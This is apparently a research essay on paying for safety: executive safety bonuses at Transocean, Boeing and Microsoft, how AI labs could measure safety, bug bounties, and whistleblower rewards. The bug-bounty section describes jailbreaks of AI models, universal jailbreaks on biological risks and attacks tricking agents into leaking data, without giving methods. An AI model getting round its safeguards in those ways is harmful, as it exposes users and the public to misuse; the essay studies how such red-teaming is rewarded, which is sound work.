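Deaths had little influence on either rate because minor incidents are much more common. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so an injury rate of 0.74 means about 150 recorded cases. A death counted as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. If the company gave 30 points for each of the nine deaths, the deaths accounted for 270 of the year's 7,133 severity points, or just under 4%.

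The targets for 2010 were 0.73 for injuries and 38.0 for severity. The results earned 95.2% of the target payment for injuries and 134.8% for severity, an average of 115%, so under the formula the executives had earned an above-target safety bonus in the year of the disaster. On the chief executive's recommendation, the board's pay committee cut the injury component to zero but kept the severity component, which reduced the safety payment to 67.4% of target.

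Across all the measures, the executives received 44.8% of their target bonuses, and the new software contributed more of that than safety did. Fortune (2011) put the total for five top executives at $898,282. Transocean had also told shareholders that 2010 was its best year for safety by its two statistical measures. A letter from the company to the US securities regulator shows that the regulator's staff asked more than once for a better justification.

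The committee had overruled the formula before. It cancelled the safety part of executives' bonuses in 2008, largely because of deaths, and their entire bonuses for 2009 after four deaths. The penalty was harsher in a year with four deaths than in one with nine. By using its discretion, the committee prevented the most embarrassing payments, but executives had little idea how much a fatal accident would reduce their bonuses.

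### Boeing's new formula and its reversal

After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, Boeing rewrote its annual bonus plan. In its commercial aircraft business, it raised the weight of operational measures from 25% to 60% and restricted those measures to safety and quality (quoted in Dunshee, 2024, *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes*).

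The next year, Boeing replaced the separate scores for its three businesses with a single score for the whole company. Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) gives the new weights as 80% for financial results and 20% for operations, which now covered progress on business milestones as well as safety. The last column of the table below shows how much the weights matter in a hypothetical year when the company scores 150% on finances and 50% on operations.

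| Plan | Financial weight | Operational weight | Bonus in the example, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all businesses | 75% | 25% | 125% |
| 2024, commercial aircraft | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 2025, whole company | 80% | 20% | 130% |

In this example, good financial results could not make up for poor safety and quality under the 2024 plan, though they could under the plans before and after it.

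The choice of measures mattered as well. The 2024 list for commercial aircraft included employee injuries, rework, and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moved down the production line. It also included delivering 737 MAX aircraft that Boeing had built before 2023 and still had in stock. Boeing counted this as a safety and quality goal, but it also rewarded output. A team can reduce rework by building things properly or by overlooking defects. Boeing (2025) reports that it has introduced unannounced safety and quality audits at five commercial aircraft sites, which should make defects harder to overlook.

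Boeing also paid for actions, requiring employees to complete safety and quality training to qualify for any 2024 bonus, according to Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout to be based on safety* (2024). A tougher condition on part of senior executives' long-term share awards required the company to survey its safety culture by the end of 2024 and, by the same deadline, set limits that would trigger a risk assessment before an aircraft could move further through production. Executives would lose 25% of the payout if the company finished in 2025, and all of it if the company finished later. The condition did not require a good survey score, so employees had no financial reason to flatter the company in their answers.

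Boeing's commercial aircraft business scored 0% for 2024. The company-wide score for 2025, which sets bonuses for more than 100,000 employees, was 131%, according to Boeing's 2026 *Proxy Statement*. Boeing had developed its 2025 production safety measures with the US aviation regulator, but the board's pay committee gave them no fixed weights and set the operational score by overall judgement.

Boeing delivered 600 commercial aircraft in 2025, the most since 2018, and said its production system had become stable enough to build 737s faster. These gains can't be attributed to the 2024 bonus plan, because Boeing had also hired a new chief executive, expanded training and changed its factory procedures, and by then it had cut the weight on safety in its bonuses. Its defence and services businesses kept the 75/25 split in 2024 and could have served as a rough comparison group, but no such comparison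 appears to have been published.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft tied senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity after two major cyberattacks and a critical government review, which it describes in *Security above all else*. From July 2024, it based one-third of the individual performance part of those bonuses on cybersecurity, and made security part of staff performance reviews, according to HR Brew (2024). TechRadar's *Microsoft set to dock bosses' pay* adds that the board's pay committee would judge the leaders' security work with advice from an independent third party, and that the board could reduce their pay.

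Security determines a smaller share of Microsoft executives' pay than the company's announcement suggests. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), individual performance determines 30% of the annual cash bonus for the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and 50% for the other top executives. Security accounts for one-third of that portion, or 10% of Nadella's cash bonus and about 17% of the others'. Shares made up 83% of Nadella's target pay, so the security part of his cash bonus was worth less than 2% of his target pay.

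Increases in Nadella's overall pay hid any penalty for the attacks. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked for a smaller cash bonus in 2024, but his total pay rose more than 60%, from $48.5 million to over $79 million. *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise* reports that in the first year of the new security measure, his cash bonus rose from $5.2 million to $9.56 million and the board scored his individual performance at 151.67% of target. That score also covered other parts of his job, so it doesn't show how the board rated his work on security.

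Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports "significant progress" on its security programme. This is the company's own assessment, and no published study appears to separate the effect of pay from the rest of the programme. The change to staff reviews may matter more than the executive bonus, since it affects many more people and could influence promotions, but its effect is also unknown.

Unlike Transocean's approach, Microsoft's relies on judgement instead of a count, so hiding a few incidents won't automatically raise anyone's score. But a board that wants to keep its chief executive happy can score generously, and outsiders will find it hard to tell.

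### Safety pay at AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a bonus formula for executives or staff that includes the safety of its models. Microsoft, which also builds AI products, comes close, but its bonus measure concerns cybersecurity. Other companies may reward safety work informally through promotions and annual reviews. AI practitioners in the 2022 interview study on hazard analysis had come across bonuses for documenting hazards.

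Anthropic already publishes goals that a bonus could be based on. Until February 2026, its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a commitment to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with safety "roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

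If bonuses depended on those grades, the people who set the goals would have a reason to choose easy ones. Publishing the goals helps because outsiders can object to any that are too easy, but outsiders can't check the grades if the evidence is confidential.

### What an AI lab could measure

AI labs have no exact equivalent of injury rates, but they could count evaluations, incidents, delays or repairs. Staff could improve any of these numbers without making the models safer.

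| Measure | How staff could game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Required evaluations completed before launch | Shorten the list of required tests, or run quick versions | Fix the list early, and have another team repeat a sample |
| Few incidents recorded | Don't report incidents, or call them ordinary bugs | Compare reports with system logs |
| Many incidents reported | Report trivial problems, or split one incident into several | Group reports by cause and review a sample |
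| Launch delays accepted for safety reasons | Announce an unrealistic date, or blame an engineering delay on safety | Keep dated records of launch plans and safety concerns |
| Flaws fixed by a deadline | Close reports without fixing the cause, or downgrade the flaw | Retest, and let another team rate severity |

Missed evaluations are probably the easiest to count. If a team completes 45 of 50 required tests, it scores 90%. But if its manager can declare the other five unnecessary, the team can score 100% without doing more work, and those five may well be the slow, expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone who doesn't share in the launch bonus should decide which tests are required.

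The effect of a safety bonus also depends on the size of other bonuses, because of the multitasking problem. Suppose an engineer gets $5,000 if the team completes every evaluation and $20,000 if the model ships on time. If the last evaluation would delay the launch, she is $15,000 better off skipping it. Even if the lab doubled the safety bonus, she would still be $10,000 better off. Boeing's 2024 plan addressed this more directly by giving less weight to financial results and more to safety and quality.

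Delays are a good sign of safety culture but a poor basis for bonuses. A team that checks a model thoroughly and finds it safe should let it launch on time, but if delays earn bonuses, that team gets nothing while one that delays needlessly gets paid. A lab could instead reward managers for following up each serious concern and recording the reasons for their decision. Somebody would then have to judge those reasons and could be too generous, as at Microsoft.

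Counting incidents has the same problem as Transocean's injury rate. Most incidents at an AI lab might be embarrassing chatbot answers, and their number could fall for years while the lab's models became more capable of helping someone carry out a major attack. Giving severe incidents extra points helps little if there are thousands of minor ones, or if the managers responsible also assign the points. If a lab instead rewards specific precautions against rare disasters, it doesn't have to infer the risk of one from everyday mistakes.

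An AI lab has an advantage over a factory because its computers can log much of what its models do. Suppose automated monitors detect 40 incidents in three months and staff independently report 28 of them, or 70%. If total reports fall the next quarter but staff still report about 70% of what the monitors find, there were probably fewer incidents. If the share drops to 40%, staff have probably become less willing to report. The lab should use this share to check its other measures but not tie bonuses to it, since staff who knew what the monitors detect could report only those incidents.

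## Bug bounties: what payment does to the number and quality of reports

A bug bounty encourages people to report flaws by paying for each one, whereas a bonus for low injury numbers gives workers a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Technology companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and some AI developers now also pay for reports of unsafe behaviour in their models. Companies record the reports and payments, so the data are much better than for safety bonuses, but they cover outsiders rather than staff.

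### From report to payment

A company first publishes which products people may test, which kinds of flaw it will pay for and the most it will pay. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles the reports that outside researchers submit. Google's security engineers check whether the flaw is real, how much damage it could do and how well the report explains it. They send real problems to the team responsible for the product and set aside duplicates. Reviewers then decide the payment. They may pay less than the published maximum if an attack works only in unusual conditions, or add a bonus for an excellent report.

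Most reports don't contain a bug to fix, so most earn nothing. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. Some hunt for bugs full-time, while others work at universities or other companies.

### Why safety flaws are harder to price

A security flaw lets someone do what a system is supposed to prevent, such as read another customer's files. Engineers can usually reproduce it, fix the code and check that the fix works. A safety flaw in an AI model is often less clear-cut. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The model may comply on one attempt and refuse on the next, and the harm depends on whether the user could have got the same help elsewhere. Some flaws are both, such as one that lets an attacker trick someone's AI agent into leaking private data.

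Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that the company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity on the draft scale depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort a working attack then requires, and how easily attackers could obtain the technique.

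Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability, to illustrate the problem. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. A bounty based on this scale could therefore pay two people very different sums for getting the same output from a model at different times.

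Bounty programs also have to decide how reliably an attack must work to earn payment. OpenAI (2026) pays for certain attacks on its AI agents only if they work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that an attack can do great damage even if it works only once. If an attack works 2% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

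But rare failures take many runs to check. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who runs it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. If it works 2% of the time, the reviewer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the top tier, which covers systems with global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, using data on 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers.

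| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before | Bugs per month, after | Average payment per bug, before | Average payment per bug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The total rose by 37%, and the number of exceptionally good reports tripled. Top-tier bugs increased by three a month, and their share of the total rose from about 1% to about 7%. The share of bugs in a middle tier fell, which suggests that some researchers moved to harder targets.

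Economists measure this kind of response by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The elasticity was 37/177, or about 0.2, for all bugs and 211/157, or about 1.3, for exceptionally good reports. These figures are rough because the average payment depends on which bugs people find as well as on the published rewards. The average payment rose by 76% even in two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards.

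If the averages in the table cover every bug, Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional bug, nearly three times the average payment, because the higher rewards also went to people who would have reported anyway. Google also got better bugs, so this figure doesn't mean it overpaid.

The evidence that the rewards caused the increase is much stronger for the most serious bugs. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, rather than a gradual rise. They estimated a jump of 10 a month for all bugs, but the plausible range was from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. For the most serious bugs, they estimated a statistically significant jump of 2.3 a month. The two programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase in serious bugs.

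Google also gave its cloud products a separate bounty programme in October 2024, which may itself have attracted attention. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier bugs and exceptionally good reports remained.

Researchers who had taken part before the change found more top-tier bugs after it and wrote more of the best reports. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher rewards, while people who come across a bug by accident will report it if the payment makes reporting worth their time, but won't do much more for a larger one.

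Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, Google's gain was partly those companies' loss, as with the blood drives that drew donors from neighbouring drives. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the company's private data but had no data on what the newcomers had done before. They stopped at six months because AI tools and competitors' reward increases in 2025 made later data harder to interpret.

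These results show that higher rewards brought in more reports, with no sign that quality fell. Google set its rewards by quality, which may be why the number of top reports rose most. But the study provides little evidence about crowding out, because Google was already paying for reports and only raised the amount. The experiments on puzzles and blood donors mostly introduced payment where there had been none.

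### What bug hunters want

Surveys help explain why money works here. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) found that money was the most important benefit for bug hunters, both in general and when choosing between programmes. Hunters also valued the chance to learn, but cared much less about reputation than earlier research had suggested. If they care little about reputation, they have little reason to worry that payment makes them look greedy, and Bénabou and Tirole's reputation model would predict little crowding out.

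People who dislike working for bounties are unlikely to appear in such a survey. Safety researchers who chose a salaried job to prevent harm may have different priorities. Even bug hunters disagree to some extent about what motivates them. AI CERTs reports that the researcher Joshua Rogers thinks recognition, not cash, motivates the serious ones.

Bug hunters complained to Akgul and colleagues mainly about the people who judge their reports, citing slow replies, disputes over how serious a bug was, and unsatisfactory mediation. Disputes over severity may be worse for safety flaws, because companies have no established scale for rating them.

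The hunters also cared about legal safe harbours, promises not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced one for AI research in January 2026. A volunteer who fears a lawsuit may find such a promise more useful than a larger reward.

### A flood of weak reports

Bounties can also attract too many reports. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 2% chance of being right. Submitting one earns $20 on average, which isn't worth an afternoon's work but may be worth five minutes with an AI tool. If each report takes two hours to check, reviewers will spend 100 hours for every real flaw they find among these reports.

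This harm, which falls on the reviewers, is separate from crowding out. It can occur without any drop in intrinsic motivation, because people are doing more of what pays.

The best-documented case is curl, free software for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project launched a bounty in 2019, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's founder, explains that the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 because junk reports, many of them written with AI, were exhausting the team. The share of reports that contained a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to below 5%.

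| Period | Bounty? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Over 15% of reports confirmed |
| 2025 | Yes | More than twice as many reports, under 5% confirmed |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer reports, after a move from HackerOne to GitHub |
| March and April 2026 | No | Back on HackerOne, with about twice as many reports as in 2025 and 15–16% confirmed |
| July 2026 | No | Project closed to vulnerability reports for the month |
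| First week of August 2026 | No | Seven reports, one confirmed |

At first the decision seemed to have worked. Then the number of reports rose higher than ever, but their quality was much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg wrote that nearly all of the reports now involved AI and that junk was no longer a problem. When someone asked online what the project had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed.

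The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the end of the bounty. It is also unclear how much of the original surge in reports the bounty had caused, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails.

The project still receives valuable reports without paying for them. It fixed 22 vulnerabilities in its October release, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. An Anthropic employee found the most serious one with the company's scanning software. Even without bounties, some reporters may be earning a salary for the work or promoting a product, and others may want public credit.

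Reports doubled after the payments stopped, which is evidence against payment having done large, lasting damage to people's willingness to report for free. But better AI tools could have raised the total enough to hide a fall among earlier reporters, and Stenberg has not published figures that separate them from new ones.

The maintainers who handled the reports showed the clearest loss of enjoyment. By spring 2026, more than one report a day was arriving, and Stenberg spent nearly all his time on them. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the July break reminded the team how much fun their work was. They feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* recorded only the seven in the table. The relief was temporary. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* explains that in late October the project began to handle less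 serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people could help.

Most of this pressure came from good reports sent after the bounty ended, so dropping rewards is not enough to protect reviewers. Stenberg wanted companies that use curl to fund more developers. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be to hire more people to check and fix flaws before offering outsiders more money to find them.

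Other projects also stopped paying. Nextcloud suspended its rewards because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions in March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* reports that this left Node.js without money for rewards. HackerOne said that AI had made it easier to find flaws in open-source software but had left projects without enough capacity to fix them.

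Google has instead become more selective about what it rewards. It paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). The new rewards favour complex flaws that AI tools still have trouble finding, so Google has to revise them often as the tools improve.

### What AI developers pay for

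In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, according to Axios's *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic began testing one that month, with rewards of up to $15,000. By 2026, three large developers had bounty programmes for safety flaws. OpenAI's terms below come from its announcements, except for the $250 minimum. That figure and the other two companies' terms come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

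| Programme | What it pays for | Payment | Access and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly harmful actions by AI agents, leaks and account abuse; excludes jailbreaks | From $250 | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Up to $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic jailbreak programme | New jailbreaks that work across many harmful biological questions | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
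| Google AI programme | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks, theft of models and similar flaws; excludes jailbreaks | Up to $20,000 | Public |

The largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, when it turned a series of temporary rounds into a permanent private programme. In the spring round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), only the first person to succeed could win the full amount. This rule saves the company from paying twice for the same flaw, but a researcher who comes second may have done just as much work and receive nothing.

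The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed no such programme at DeepSeek and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws.

Companies have published little about the results of their bug bounties. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, so nearly all participants earned nothing. They may have enjoyed the challenge, hoped to win or wanted to help, but the figures don't distinguish between these motives.

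*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six flaws, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's older security programme rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it had been running for much longer, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

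The low number of safety awards could mean that OpenAI's products were already robust, that few people had heard of the programme, or that the company was interpreting its rules narrowly. According to the essay, the first explanation is the most likely, but OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why. Publishing the number of rejected reports, with reasons, would help outsiders judge between these explanations. If the typical payment really is close to $250, such a small reward could also discourage volunteers without attracting professionals.

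### Effects on staff and volunteers

Bounties are generally for outsiders. Wang and colleagues define them as rewards for external participants, and OpenAI invites outside researchers in its announcements without mentioning employees. It makes sense to exclude staff from the ordinary scheme, because an engineer who could claim $50,000 for a flaw might delay reporting it until the bounty opened, or even introduce a flaw deliberately. An excluded employee could still pass the flaw to a friend and share the reward.

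The effect of bounties on the motivation of salaried staff is unknown. Google's data include only bugs that outsiders reported, so they can't show whether its own engineers searched more or less after the increase. Wang and colleagues also don't determine whether Google's engineers would have found the same bugs anyway.

In theory, bug bounties could weaken or strengthen safety culture inside a lab. A safety researcher who finds a jailbreak as part of her job might resent an outsider being paid $50,000 for a similar one. She might also conclude that the company values individual flaws more than the staff who look for them every day. But a large bounty could show her that managers take the problem seriously, especially if they fix the flaws that outsiders find.

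The curl project provides firmer evidence of a different risk, which is that bounties can exhaust the people who review the reports. If an AI lab has its safety researchers review them, a popular bounty could take up time they would have spent investigating unreported dangers. The high number of reports would then look like progress even as the lab's own research slowed down.

Many people already look for jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media. If the most skilled of them join a private programme and sign non-disclosure agreements, the company may learn more about flaws while the public learns less. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether the company had fixed a flaw or ignored it. No one has published a count of how many volunteers have stopped posting for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

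A company can easily justify keeping secret a method of getting help with biological weapons, at least until it has fixed the flaw, but it is harder to justify hiding how many flaws there are, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. In its July announcement, OpenAI says that participants must sign an agreement but doesn't say what it covers. Curl's policy is to publish every report, including invalid ones, once the team has dealt with it. An AI lab could not safely publish everything, but it could let participants reveal that they had reported a serious flaw and whether the company had fixed it.

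## Whistleblower rewards: experiments and programme records

Whistleblower rewards are payments that public authorities make, usually to insiders, for information about wrongdoing. Unlike with a bug bounty, the company doesn't decide what to pay for or who hears about the results. The United States has paid these rewards for decades, and researchers have studied thousands of the resulting cases. Nearly all of that research is about fraud, so applying it to AI labs assumes that people report a dangerous model for much the same reasons as they report a false invoice.

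### Two American programmes

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army. The law lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government, on the government's behalf. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes the process. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates, usually for about two years, before deciding whether to join. It joins about a quarter of cases. A successful whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department joins and 25% to 30% if it does not.

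Companies that lose must pay the government three times its loss, plus penalties. A company that cheated the government out of $2 million would owe at least $6 million, and a whistleblower with a 20% share would get at least $1.2 million. The law excludes suits that copy an earlier one or repeat accusations that are already public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has run its own programme since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies for an award by voluntarily providing original information that leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of those sanctions. A tip therefore earns nothing if it leads to a fine of $900,000, but at least $110,000 if the fine is $1.1 million.

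Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department, and Mondaq puts their awards for the year at over $330 million. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded over $60 million to 48 people. Cases take years, so most of those 48 had sent their tips much earlier, but the figures suggest that few tips to the SEC lead to an award.

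### Experiments on money and conscience

An employee may feel disloyal to her colleagues if she reports her employer, but if she stays silent, she may feel she has failed the people who will be harmed. A reward could weaken her sense of duty or make her feel more disloyal.

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) reports experimental surveys of a representative panel of over 2,000 employees, comparing rewards with legal protection, a duty to report, and liability for failing to report. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting. The surveys also showed signs of a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think oneself more principled than other people, so they may overstate crowding out, as other surveys about payment may.

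In a smaller study, Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg gave 166 graduate accounting students descriptions of frauds and asked how likely a potential whistleblower was to report them. According to ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), the students expected more reporting when the whistleblower would get a reward. But when the fraud was too small to qualify under the reward programme, they thought a prompt report was less likely.

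In the university announcement *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017), Wainberg attributes the effect to crowding out, in which talk of money turns a moral choice into a cost-benefit analysis. A simpler explanation is that a minimum threshold for rewards gives people a reason to wait. If the minimum is $1 million and a fraud has so far cost $800,000, someone who waits a few months may qualify for a reward. She may therefore report the fraud late even if she cares about it as much as before.

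Removing the minimum from a reward scheme for AI would remove the reason to wait, but it would not restore a sense of duty that the money had weakened. A scheme that paid only after an AI system had caused a set amount of damage would be particularly bad, because the best reports come before any damage.

Neither study observed anyone reporting anything. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo came closer with a laboratory game in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2017; published 2020). They divided 324 students into firms of one manager and two employees, plus groups of six who played the public. After team-building tasks, the manager could break the law. Breaking the law made money for everyone in the firm and cost each member of the public $1.

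Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward, leaving them $2.50 better off. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the lawbreaking hurt them, and whether they could judge whistleblowers by sending a smiling or frowning face.

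| Public knows of its losses? | Public can judge? | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21% | 61% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 31% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 19% |
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 55% |

Rewards raised reporting substantially in three of the four comparisons. Butler and colleagues found no sign that rewards were less effective when others could judge the whistleblower, although they can be in Bénabou and Tirole's reputation model. Members of the public were more likely to approve of whistleblowers who received a reward, perhaps because they took the reward as a sign that reporting was right.

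In the third row, where the public knew of its losses but could not judge anyone, the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues suggest that employees felt a stronger duty to report when the victims knew they were being hurt, and that the money crowded out this duty. However, each of those two groups had only 16 employees, so the difference between 25% and 19% is a single person. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test this kind of crowding out, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

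Their findings about judgement may be more useful for AI. When the public didn't know about the harm, employees who were offered a reward reported about half as often if they might be judged. An AI researcher who reports a danger before it causes harm is in a similar position, because people outside the lab can't see what she may have saved them from. She may look disloyal, so keeping her name confidential could matter as much as paying her.

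The manager in the game lost only $7, but the stakes were real in Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, where employees of the Afghan education ministry reported confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some were offered money for reporting an absence, and some were given examples of the penalties that absentees might face. Among those who knew of the penalties, 15% reported a colleague when offered no money, and fewer did when offered it. Fiorin attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others.

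Employees at an AI lab could feel the same aversion if a report would get a colleague dismissed. It should be weaker if the report describes how a model behaves and doesn't accuse anyone. A lab or regulator could reduce it by asking first what the danger is and only later, if at all, who was responsible.

### What happened when rewards increased

Dey and colleagues studied 5,138 suits under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions raised the likely rewards in only some parts of the country. One, for instance, allowed whistleblowers to claim more in damages than they had first alleged. The researchers compared changes in the affected districts with changes elsewhere, which largely rules out national trends as an explanation.

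The affected courts received 6.9% more suits, and the additional suits appear to have been at least as good as the earlier ones. The Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5% longer on average, whereas it should have dismissed more cases quickly if the extra money had mainly attracted weak ones. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%.

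Like Google's bug bounty, these rewards already existed and only became larger, so the study can't show how people's motives changed when rewards were first introduced. Butler and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who found that employees exposed 14% of corporate frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offered no reward and 41% where it did. But those industries also differ in other ways, such as how much business they do with the government.

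Rewards can also prevent wrongdoing without being paid out, because managers who fear a tip may behave better. Berger and Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). When the SEC's programme began in 2011, some states already had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud at companies in which state pension funds held shares. Companies covered by those laws already faced the risk of a paid whistleblower, so they served as a comparison group.

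The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies, relative to the comparison group. The state laws had reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where they offered whistleblowers more money. These estimates come from a score that predicts manipulation from a company's accounts, not from a count of actual frauds. Companies might also have learned to produce accounts that score better.

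Deterrence could be valuable at an AI lab because the aim is to prevent a dangerous launch, not to punish it afterwards. It can also work even if rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation. A manager who thinks one of 50 engineers might report a skipped test has a reason to run the test, even if none of them would report it.

### What whistleblowers gain and lose

Rewards partly make up for what whistleblowers lose. Dey and colleagues read the court papers of 897 employees who had first complained inside the company. By the employees' accounts, companies ignored 60% of the complaints, tried to cover up 10% and investigated 6%. Companies fired 37% of these employees and harassed 16%, and about a fifth reported no retaliation. People suing their employer have a reason to describe it harshly, and employees whose complaints the company resolved would rarely end up in court.

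Public records suggest a smaller long-term cost than those accounts imply. The researchers compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same firm and estimated that their income was about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. This is a rough figure, because it is based on the median income of the neighbourhoods where people lived. Dey and colleagues set it against the reward that an average whistleblower could expect:

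    18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

That average was nearly three years' pay for a typical employee, but more than four in five filers would receive nothing. The rest would receive about $760,000 each, typically four years after filing.

The calculation is less favourable at a frontier AI lab. An engineer on $320,000, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range, would earn $140,000 in a little over five months. If whistleblowing cut her income by the same 7% to 9%, the loss would cancel out the expected reward in five or six years, not counting any shares she gave up. A reward that matters to a hospital clerk may not matter to her, although AI companies are big enough to incur much larger penalties.

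### Whether rewards weaken internal reporting

In 2014 two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and a part of the Bank of England, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. According to ProMarket's *Whistleblowers are Motivated by Moral Reasons Above Monetary Ones*, the Financial Conduct Authority thought rewards could encourage malicious reports, tempt people to entrap colleagues, and stop organisations from building effective internal reporting channels. It also considered the American programme ineffective because so few people received awards.

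The regulators also said there was no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of reports. Butler and colleagues call this incorrect, and the later findings of Dey and colleagues contradict it more directly. The worry about entrapment is harder to test, because someone who had encouraged a fraud in order to report it would be unlikely to admit it in court.

Britain has since moved towards rewards. In November 2025 its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases, a range similar to that of the American programmes.

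The concern that rewards draw reports away from internal channels is the most relevant to AI labs. A company can fix a problem much faster than a regulator can finish an investigation, and its staff understand the technology better. If a large reward leads a researcher to take her evidence to a lawyer instead of her manager, a dangerous model could stay in use for months longer.

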